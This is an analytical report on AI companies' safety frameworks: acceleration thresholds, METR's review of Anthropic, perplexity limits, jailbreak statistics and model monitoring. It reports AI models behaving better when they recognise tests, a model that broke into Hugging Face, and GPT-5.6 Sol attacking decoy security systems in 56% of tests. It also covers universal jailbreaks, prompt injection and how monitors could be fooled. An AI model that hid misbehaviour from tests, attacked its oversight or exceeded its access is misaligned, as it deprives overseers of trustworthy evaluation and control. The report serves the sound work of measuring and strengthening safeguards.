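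Here *C* is a model's score and *t* is its release date. The threshold is crossed if *r*/*r*₀ is at least 5 and the two models were released at least three months apart. If a company releases models more often than that, the comparison uses an older model.

Anterola and colleagues applied this test to Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 in April 2026 on Anthropic's own version of the index. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 about four and a half months earlier, so Anthropic's models were improving at about 43.6 points a year. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rate had been 16.4 points a year. The rate had therefore risen by a factor of 2.66, well short of the threshold of 5. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross that threshold.

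The example takes its trend from two models instead of a fitted line, and its scores are approximate. The ratio would fall to 2.4 if the gain between those two models were 2 points higher and rise to 3.0 if it were 2 points lower, but the verdict would be the same in both cases.

Relying on release dates is a bigger weakness. A company that achieved a 30-point gain in 134 days would just cross the threshold, but it could reduce the measured ratio to about 3.3 by holding the model back until day 200. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when a model became available inside the company, and they suggest that outside auditors may be needed to establish that date.

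### One extra year of progress

Five times the trend for three months and twice the trend for a year add the same amount of progress. The extra progress, measured in years at the normal rate, is the speed multiple minus one, times the duration in years:

- (5 − 1) × ¼ = 1 year
- (2 − 1) × 1 = 1 year

Anterola and colleagues use this sum to connect OpenAI's threshold to Anthropic's, assuming that OpenAI's "several months" means three months and that the two companies have the same baseline rate.

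The two rules still treat some cases very differently. A company that progressed at twice the trend rate for five years would gain five extra years of progress without crossing the proposed threshold, but it would meet the first of Anthropic's conditions after one year. A better rule might limit the total extra progress, regardless of how fast or over how long it accumulated. On the figures above, Anthropic gained about 0.6 extra years of progress between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview alone.

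The proposed trigger also applies only after the acceleration has happened. A new model's score reflects research done before that model existed, so the next gain may be faster still. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and say it makes the threshold conservative, so every company should be willing to accept it. The delay does reduce the risk of false alarms, but it is not cautious about public safety. By the time the trigger applied, a company would have made at least 15 months of normal progress in three months. If it then took six months to build stronger safeguards and kept developing at the same speed, its models would advance by another two and a half years of normal progress before the safeguards were ready.

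A company therefore needs to prepare its safeguards at an earlier warning point. Anthropic's policy allows for this by counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one, but an outsider can't easily check what a company expects.

### What Anthropic reports about itself

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so an independent check would need the underlying work records and different raters.

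Even an accurate estimate of the share of work Claude leads wouldn't show the rate of progress, because Claude might lead a quarter of the work while a shortage of computing power or good ideas held back the rest. Staff surveys have a similar problem. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model felt about 12 times as productive on average. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because individual productivity isn't the same as the speed of a whole company.

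Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, but Anthropic added that it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

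A fuller assessment followed on the same day. Between August and October, METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they held about 15 interviews and examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

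The benchmark estimate behind this was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The data therefore don't establish whether the rate has doubled.

The choice of baseline matters too. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If progress ran at 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounted for 80% of the extra 0.9, progress without AI would have run at about 1.18 times the old rate. AI would then have made research about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which is less than the doubling in Anthropic's policy. But the policy also counts a doubling that the company expects, and METR saw no major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. thezvi's *AI R&D Is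 Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Anthropic would still be far below the proposed common minimum of five times the trend.

Few people can check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason to withhold research methods, but a weaker one to withhold benchmark scores, which reveal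 much more about a company's pace than about its methods.

The scores of unreleased models were especially important to METR's estimate. Someone who applied the proposed common threshold to public models and release dates could miss an acceleration already under way inside the company.

### Misalignment thresholds and models that recognise tests

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework includes thresholds for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. These thresholds cover models that understand their situation and can evade oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the models undermining human control. The company calls the thresholds exploratory and sets no acceptance criteria for them, so outsiders have no standard for judging whether it has reduced the risk enough to use such a model.

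One possible criterion is how often a model misbehaves in tests, for example by disabling a monitor or lying about what it has done. This rate is informative only if the model behaves the same way outside tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

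Models also behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning showed awareness of a test, and more when the researchers suppressed that awareness. Anterola and colleagues note that recent system cards describe growing awareness of tests.

A behavioural score is weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 3,000 independent tests. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour is about 0.1%. But if it recognised 90% of the tests and behaved well in those for that reason, only the other 300 are informative, and the bound rises to about 1%. If it recognised all of them and behaved well for that reason, the result gives no bound. Testers rarely know how many tests a model recognised, because it can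 recognise a test without mentioning it.

More realistic tests would help, as would monitoring models during ordinary use inside a company. Developers can also check a model's internal workings for signs that it has recognised a test. None of these methods yet provides a measurable criterion.

### Perplexity as a common measure

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit based on perplexity, a much older measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity. The measure applies to the base model, before further training to reason or follow instructions.

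A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate log-perplexity, a tester takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, averages these over all *N* tokens and reverses the sign:

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(next token), and perplexity = *e*^*L*

Lower perplexity means better predictions. If a model gave one token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity would be 4. On average, it would be as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

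OpenAI measures its models on its own internal code. The middle columns below convert its figures on the assumption that they use natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
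| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | Further major abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, set by perplexity and other measurements, and not to go past it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another AI reads the reasoning a model writes down before it acts, and he expects this to become less effective as models improve. He doesn't say what the limit should be, though he clearly thinks the range from 0.68 to 0.70 calls for new precautions.

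On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that society should limit how far superintelligent AI can surpass people, and that developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They describe perplexity as the company's closest approximation of "model IQ", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). For the first threshold, they would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

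### What perplexity could and could not show

Perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computing power because it falls when researchers, or their AI systems, find a way to train a better model with the same number of operations. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a personal capacity in response to the essay. The blogger thezvi (2026) quotes the response in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and agrees that the measure is useful.

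A limit based on perplexity also partly addresses the objection that a progress trigger comes too late. Developers can measure perplexity during training and can often predict its final value from smaller training runs, so they could stop before reaching the limit instead of finding out after release that they had passed it.

But perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. As thezvi points out, perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved enormously in the almost three years between them. Under a limit based only on perplexity, the two models would have counted as nearly equal.

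A value also doesn't show which abilities a model will have. The associations in the table come from looking back at finished models. In a response that thezvi quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values. Pachocki says he doesn't know what will emerge below 0.70. The relationship between perplexity and intelligence also changes as models improve. Some text is unpredictable, so perplexity has a minimum above 1, but nobody knows what it is. Pachocki expects smaller reductions near that minimum to bring larger gains in intelligence, so a fixed step in perplexity would become less cautious over time.

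Comparing companies is even harder because they use different test texts and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other splits it into 800, the first reports a log-perplexity of 1.0 and the second reports 1.25. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, but a company whose training data resembled the test text would still have an advantage.

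Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values because the values come from the company's private code, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes. Publishing the code wouldn't solve this, since later models could train on it and score well from memory. An independent body could instead keep a secret set of newly written text and test every company's base models on it, but it would need access to models that companies normally keep private.

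Ajeya Cotra welcomed the data and called perplexity "a natural metric to track" for limits on the pace of AI. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies catastrophic risks, worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI itself admits the test set is small. He also called on Anthropic and Google to publish their perplexity values. Anthropic has said that it prefers tests of capabilities, though Thezvi complains that it hasn't named a specific alternative.

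The condition for passing the limit is the less developed half of the proposal. "Reliably monitor" is no more measurable than "meaningful uplift" until OpenAI specifies how many harmful actions a monitor must catch, of what kind, and with how many false alarms. A tester could hide known acts of sabotage among ordinary tasks and count how many the monitor found. But a model that detected the test might reason more openly than it would in real use, so the monitor's score could be too high for the same reason as the model's own. OpenAI also does not say who would enforce the limits, and Altman calls the plan "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

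## Measuring whether safeguards are strong enough

A capability threshold specifies when a company must strengthen its safeguards, but not how strong they must become. A company could detect a dangerous ability on time, add a filter that stops one misuse attempt in ten, and truthfully say it had applied "stronger safeguards". The safeguards need a control indicator with its own pass mark, and few companies have published one. One reason is that the methods are new; Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) called them "nascent". Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that updated frameworks still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

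### Standards in words and in numbers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which the company replaced in February 2026, set a typical qualitative standard. Before releasing a model that had crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to red-team its safeguards by having testers act as attackers. The tests had to show that people with realistic access and resources were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. One tester might read "highly unlikely" as a one-in-ten chance and another as one in a thousand. "Consistently" could mean half the time or nearly always.

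In a footnote, Anthropic said that it had not tried to set the number of hours, the level of access or the pass mark. It argued that a principled pass mark would depend on how well it monitored the model's use and how quickly it could repair a failure. This is reasonable, because a failure matters less if staff repair it within an hour. But Anthropic could have set a pass mark for the whole system, covering prevention, detection and repair.

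OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets an even shorter standard, under which the company does not deploy a High model until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". The same standard applies to a Critical model during development. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards met it.

In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI measured safeguards numerically by counting the universal jailbreaks it could find in four leading models. Universal jailbreaks are prompting techniques that reliably get past a model's safeguards across an area of risk. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that each model was tested with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, all built from publicly documented techniques. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in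 one of five risk domains. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Two testers with the same attacks and requests should agree on whether a model passes such a test. The threshold is still debatable, because an attack that worked on 70% of requests would not count but would be very useful to an attacker. FAR.AI also published a minimal standard for safeguards alongside the results, but meeting it doesn't make a model secure.

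### What "fewer than 1% of attacks succeed" leaves open

Suppose a company promises that fewer than 1% of attacks on its safeguards will succeed. If an attacker has a chance *p* of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, the company would have to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a success to show a rate that low with 95% confidence.

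This affects the calculation that links safeguards to a risk tolerance, in which *c* was the share of harm that the safeguards prevent. A company that blocks 99% of attempts might set *c* at 99%. But if attackers each make 100 attempts and need only one success, the safeguards would stop only 37% of attackers. The cyber calculation described earlier required attackers' effective access to fall to about 1.5%, which a 1% success rate per attempt wouldn't necessarily achieve.

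Attack success rates are easy to misread when tests allow different numbers of attempts. The AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker in December that includes tests of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page take control of an AI agent. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. A success rate of 1% per attempt would be worse, because attackers would then succeed within 15 attempts about 14% of the time.

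Treating attempts as independent is also a strong assumption. If 1% of forbidden questions always get an answer and the other 99% never do, repeating a question doesn't help. Persistence may help in other cases. iAfrica reports that the tracker found safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakening under sustained pressure. A company can limit attempts by banning users. If it reliably stopped each attacker after ten attempts, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt would have just under a 10% chance of succeeding at least once.

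The attacker's skill can matter more than any of this. Based on FAR.AI's counts, about 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were about 2% and 46%, so a company could report either success rate for the same model, depending on who tested it.

The test also has to specify which answers the attacker needs, because getting ten particular answers is harder than getting one. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success and the attacker made up to 100 attempts per answer, the chance of getting all ten would be only about 1%. A universal jailbreak removes most of that protection, because the technique that gets the first answer will probably get the rest. This is a good reason to count universal jailbreaks separately from single harmful answers.

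Even the clean results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't rule out a universal jailbreak. With no success in 1,000 random attacks, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.3%. At that rate, another search of the same size would have a 95% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. The true rate may be far lower, but the test was too small to show that.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement doesn't give the attackers' skill, time or number of attempts, and it leaves further details of the safeguard tests to the system card. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* criticises comparisons with a company's previous model because they can show improvement without showing whether the new model is secure.

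The model did not refuse the remaining 8.5% of requests, so an attacker would have a better-than-even chance of getting at least one answer in eight independent attempts. OpenAI also uses safety classifiers. If these stopped 90% of harmful requests and failed independently of the model's refusals, 0.85% of requests would get through. But a request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the classifiers, much as one burst engine disabled all three hydraulic systems on the DC-10.

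### The Frontier Model Forum's rating system

A success rate counts every failure equally, whether the jailbreak produces a slightly rude answer or a working cyberattack. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework for grading failures of cyber safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework resembles CVSS, which security teams use to score software flaws. Kumari writes in *Explained* that it is meant to provide a common way to measure severity and help developers see which weaknesses need attention.

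The draft has four components, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure severity, and the other two measure likelihood.

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
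| Ease of deployment | Needs continuous guidance from a skilled person | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Tom's Hardware reports that the scores for severity and likelihood add up to a final rating from low to critical, with capability gain acting as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. Without some such rule, a simple sum could rank a jailbreak that barely helps anyone above one that gives an attacker almost the full power of the model. A well-known jailbreak with a gain of 1 and the maximum score on everything else would total 10, while one with a gain of 3 and scores of 2 elsewhere would total 9.

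The draft is version 1.0 and is open for comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises against relying on the system before then. In the meantime, it would be useful to have several teams rate the same jailbreaks and compare their ratings. Testers may interpret terms such as "novice" and "little effort" differently, and a rating is measurable only if competent testers usually agree on it.

Anthropic had published a similar draft in July 2026, also limited to cyber. It adds up scores on four very similar scales to reach a level from 0 to 4, and scoring stops at level 0 if the jailbreak offers no capability gain. Staff can raise the calculated level but cannot lower it, so an outsider who scores a jailbreak independently knows the lowest level Anthropic should give it.

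Both drafts measure capability gain against the tools available at the time, so the same failure can become less serious over time. Anthropic gives the example of a model jailbroken to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. This would have been a serious failure in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today the gain would be zero because every security scanner detects it.

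A moving baseline makes sense for deciding what to repair first, but it works less well as a control indicator, because average severity could fall from one year to the next without any improvement in a company's safeguards. The Forum's baseline also includes other language models with weaker safeguards. If a rival released a model that freely helped with an attack, a jailbreak that got the same help from a well-protected model would score zero for capability gain. SB 53 does not let a developer discount such help because another company's model also provides it.

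A severity rating describes a failure already found, and the number of failures found depends on how hard people look. To turn ratings into a safeguard standard, a company would need to specify how much effort goes into the search and what it will do about the failures found. For example, using invented figures, it might promise not to release a model if an outside team finds any jailbreak rated high or critical in 500 hours of testing, and to fix any found later within seven days.

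### RAND's security levels

Companies must also stop attackers from stealing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because a thief can run the model without its safeguards. Anthropic cited RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* as guidance on this. RAND defines five security levels by the kind of attacker that a system could probably stop:

- Level 1 covers an amateur with several days and up to $1,000.
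- Level 2 covers a lone professional with several weeks and up to $10,000.
- Level 3, the grade in the earlier Cybench example, covers criminal syndicates and insiders, on the scale of ten professionals with several months and $1 million.
- Level 4 covers routine operations by leading state agencies, with about 100 people, a year and $10 million.
- Level 5 covers the most capable states' top-priority operations, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

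These definitions specify the attacker's skill, time and budget, which a promise about 1% of attacks does not. They also help in interpreting tests of misuse safeguards. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost more than $14,200, since its search had reached that cost without finding one. That is only slightly above the level 2 budget. The comparison is rough because RAND's budgets are for whole operations, but it suggests that the result is not evidence about whether the safeguards would stop a well-funded criminal group.

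Safeguards against theft are easier to audit than safeguards against misuse. An auditor can count the copies of a model's weights, list the people who can read them and check whether former employees have lost access. Professional auditors already assess companies against security standards such as SOC 2 and NIST 800-53. Many of these controls stay the same when a company trains a new model, whereas testers must re-examine misuse safeguards after each major change. Violations are also easier to define. No ordinary customer of a closed model needs a copy of its weights, but a security researcher and a criminal may ask the model the same question.

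In version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the misuse standard relied on the phrase "highly unlikely", while the security standard named the attackers it covered, including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and state programmes that use untargeted methods. The security standard excluded states that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic expected to need roughly 5–10% of its employees in security and related work. It also planned regular tests by independent experts and an audit of a sample of its controls.

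The standard was specific enough for readers to see a weakness in it. The list included Anthropic's employees, but a footnote excluded the insiders best placed to steal the weights, those who had standing access to systems that process them or could request temporary access. RAND's third level includes insider threats, so Anthropic's standard was narrower on that point.

An audit can establish that controls exist and work as designed, but not that they would defeat a year-long attack by 100 people. Nobody is likely to pay for a test on that scale, and a company that knows of no thefts may have missed one. The 5–10% figure measures effort rather than protection. Deciding whether the controls could probably stop such an attacker still requires expert judgement.

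### OpenAI's monitoring figures

Some safeguards protect against the model itself. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models in training and testing. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a system in which detectors first inspect a model's internal activity at every token. The detectors pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning.

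OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. When the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If both periods lasted the full 30 minutes, one after the other, about an hour could pass between detection and the decision to pause.

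That hour begins only when the monitoring system detects something. Suppose the system misses one violation in ten but sends every alert on time. OpenAI would meet its 30-minute target, but a tenth of the violations would continue with no alert. A detection rate would therefore measure safety better than either time limit, but the August post doesn't include one. It also omits a false-alarm rate, which matters because teams that receive too many false alarms may start to dismiss real ones.

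OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors, and says this varies substantially between workloads. The estimate helps other developers plan, and it shows that monitoring is expensive enough for a company under pressure to want to cut it. Like the share of employees working on security, the figure doesn't show how many violations are caught.

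OpenAI's September announcement about Astra added measured results, including the refusal rates and tests with decoy targets. In these tests, a model given a very hard hacking task could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Both models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, so the figures describe the models' behaviour rather than the strength of those safeguards.

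| Published figure | Status | What an outsider would need to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert within 30 minutes of detection | Target | Time-stamped logs, or permission to stage violations |
| Pause unless staff rule out a real violation within 30 minutes | Internal rule | Unannounced drills |
| Monitoring uses about 20% of monitored computing power | Company estimate | Computing records |
| Astra refuses 91.5% of cyber jailbreak requests | Measured by OpenAI | OpenAI's test set and scoring rules |
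| Astra attacks no decoys, against 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Measured by OpenAI | The test environment and models without cyber safeguards |

An outsider with ordinary access could independently check the safeguards by writing new requests and measuring how often the released version of Astra refuses them. This wouldn't reproduce the 91.5%, because the requests would be different and other layers might block some of them. Checking any of the remaining figures requires OpenAI's cooperation.

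The two time limits would be the easiest to verify with that cooperation. An outside team could stage harmless violations at random times and record when the alert arrived and when the activity stopped. If 59 independent drills all met the limits, the team could be 95% confident that the system meets them at least 95% of the time for violations of that kind. The drills would also give a first estimate of the missing detection rate, if the team designed the violations itself and the monitoring staff didn't know what to expect.

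## Why companies keep most criteria qualitative

Companies could easily publish some of the figures missing from their frameworks. OpenAI could state what share of violations its monitors must catch, and Anthropic could state how many hours of attack its safeguards must survive. Companies and outside observers have given five explanations for such gaps: the science is too immature, fixed tests go out of date or become targets to optimize for, dangerous details must stay secret, precise promises put a company at too great a competitive disadvantage, and precise promises create legal risk. Anthropic's policy offers the best evidence for judging these explanations, because the company has published nine versions since 2023 and recorded its reasons for many of the changes.

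### How Anthropic moved from tests to arguments

In October 2024, more than a year before the large 2026 rewrite of its framework, Anthropic stopped requiring staff to run tests named in advance. Instead, they had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also dropped the rule about spending 1% of the training cost and the sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. The self-replication test, which had been a trigger for ASL-3, became a checkpoint for further study because the company no longer thought self-replication called for ASL-3 safeguards.

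| Version | In force from | Main changes to the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Named tests, some with numerical pass marks |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | An argued case in place of named tests |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers insiders with access to the weights |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Risk Reports, and no promise to pause regardless of rivals |
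| 3.1 | April 2026 | New definition of the automated research threshold |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Oversight trust can request outside review |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New wording for the upper biological and chemical threshold |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Automated research threshold harder to meet, and redactions disclosed |

Version 2.2 still contained many numbers. Anthropic promised a full assessment when a model reached four times the "effective compute" of the last one it had fully assessed, or after six months of accumulated improvements from methods such as fine-tuning. Effective compute combines computing power with better algorithms, so a model with four times as much performs as if the company had trained the old one with four times the computing power. For its upper threshold on automated research, Anthropic estimated that computing power had grown 4.2-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency 2.8-fold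 and later improvements threefold, or about 35-fold combined. Two years of such growth in one year would be 35², or roughly 1,200-fold, which the company rounded to 1,000.

The consequences were also fairly specific. If a model needed ASL-3 security that Anthropic could not yet provide, even through temporary measures, the company would delete the model's weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place. But very few of the framework's numbers determined whether a model had reached the capability threshold, since most covered when Anthropic would test and what it would do afterwards. Anthropic still had to judge whether a model could "significantly help" a person with basic technical training.

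Anthropic had promised to hold back its models until they met the required safeguards, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and presented the most demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry. Separately, it replaced lists of required safeguards for future models with a request for "a strong argument", for example that small teams would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic conceded that developers might differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

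Anthropic now makes its arguments in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding public goals. One goal, which comes close to a measurable criterion, is that the company's internal testers should become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its public bug bounty programme combined.

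Anthropic's description of catastrophic risk also no longer includes figures. Its 2023 policy gave thousands of deaths as an example, but the company now describes catastrophic risk as harm on the scale of "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It addresses the numerical definitions in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

Anthropic's policy has become less measurable overall, although some parts are now more verifiable. Its procedures still include some numerical requirements. At least 200 employees must see each unredacted Risk Report, and the report must describe the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The company must also disclose each redaction. An auditor could check all three requirements. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the reviewers don't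 judge whether the outcomes were safe.

Only the automated research threshold kept a number through every revision. In July, Anthropic set it at twice the rate of progress it would expect without much help from AI, or twice the fastest sustained rate it had seen without such help, whichever is higher. Suppose the fastest past rate was 10 points a year on some index, and a shortage of computing power would now reduce progress without AI to 6. If AI raised it to 12, that would count as a doubling under a literal reading of the April wording, but the July wording would require 20. The company argued that a steady overall rate is no sign of runaway self-improvement, which the threshold is meant to catch. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A model that could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost would now also meet the threshold.

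### Flexibility and accountability

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea for these policies in 2023 and later led the drafting of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. He has defended the rewrite as correcting design flaws. By his account, the policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says that getting a careful company to stop alone while others continued was never a core aim.

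His main example of success is the ASL-3 standard for misuse. Building strong filters against jailbreaks required help from many departments with other priorities, and a public target gave them a common reason to cooperate. That target was ambitious but achievable. He doesn't think the next level was achievable, because it appeared to require protecting models against state-backed thieves, possibly within two years. He saw no plausible way to do that without halting development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much, so staff had an intimidating ideal but no practical plan.

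Karnofsky also says the old policy put staff under great pressure to conclude that a model had not crossed an upper threshold, because Anthropic would have had to slow down or stop if it declared that one had. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he expects people to write more honestly about risk when an unwelcome conclusion has less severe consequences.

SaferAI, the organisation behind the cyber risk models described earlier, criticised the move away from precise criteria when it began in 2024. It called version 2.0 a step backwards because the thresholds and safeguards were less specific, so the public had to trust the company instead of being able to verify its commitments. SaferAI is not a neutral critic, since it promotes quantitative risk modelling, but its objection applies even more strongly to version 3.0.

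Karnofsky's account of the pressure on staff partly supports SaferAI's argument. Setting a pass mark in advance and having an outsider run the test would have made it harder for commercial pressure to influence the verdict. Anthropic instead removed the automatic consequence. This probably makes candid reports more likely, but it also makes it easier for the company to report a high risk and carry on.

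He answers that outsiders can compare what companies publish, and that a good Risk Report from one company will embarrass a rival that publishes a poor one. That pressure may work for the amount of detail, but it works less well for the level of risk, because readers can't rank two companies' safeguards if the companies tested them differently.

### Immature science

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it gave three reasons for the old version's structural problems. Models had entered a "zone of ambiguity" in which nobody could say whether they had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for higher levels alone. Only the first reason concerns measurement, since the other two would be reasons not to promise a pause even if the company could measure the risk precisely.

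Test results can leave the level of risk unclear. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests the company could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial gave unclear results about models the company had already replaced. Karnofsky reports that more than nine months after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, it still lacked compelling evidence that they had been necessary.

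*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face and, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had underestimated what it could do. A threshold can't trigger safeguards in time if the company underestimates the model's abilities.

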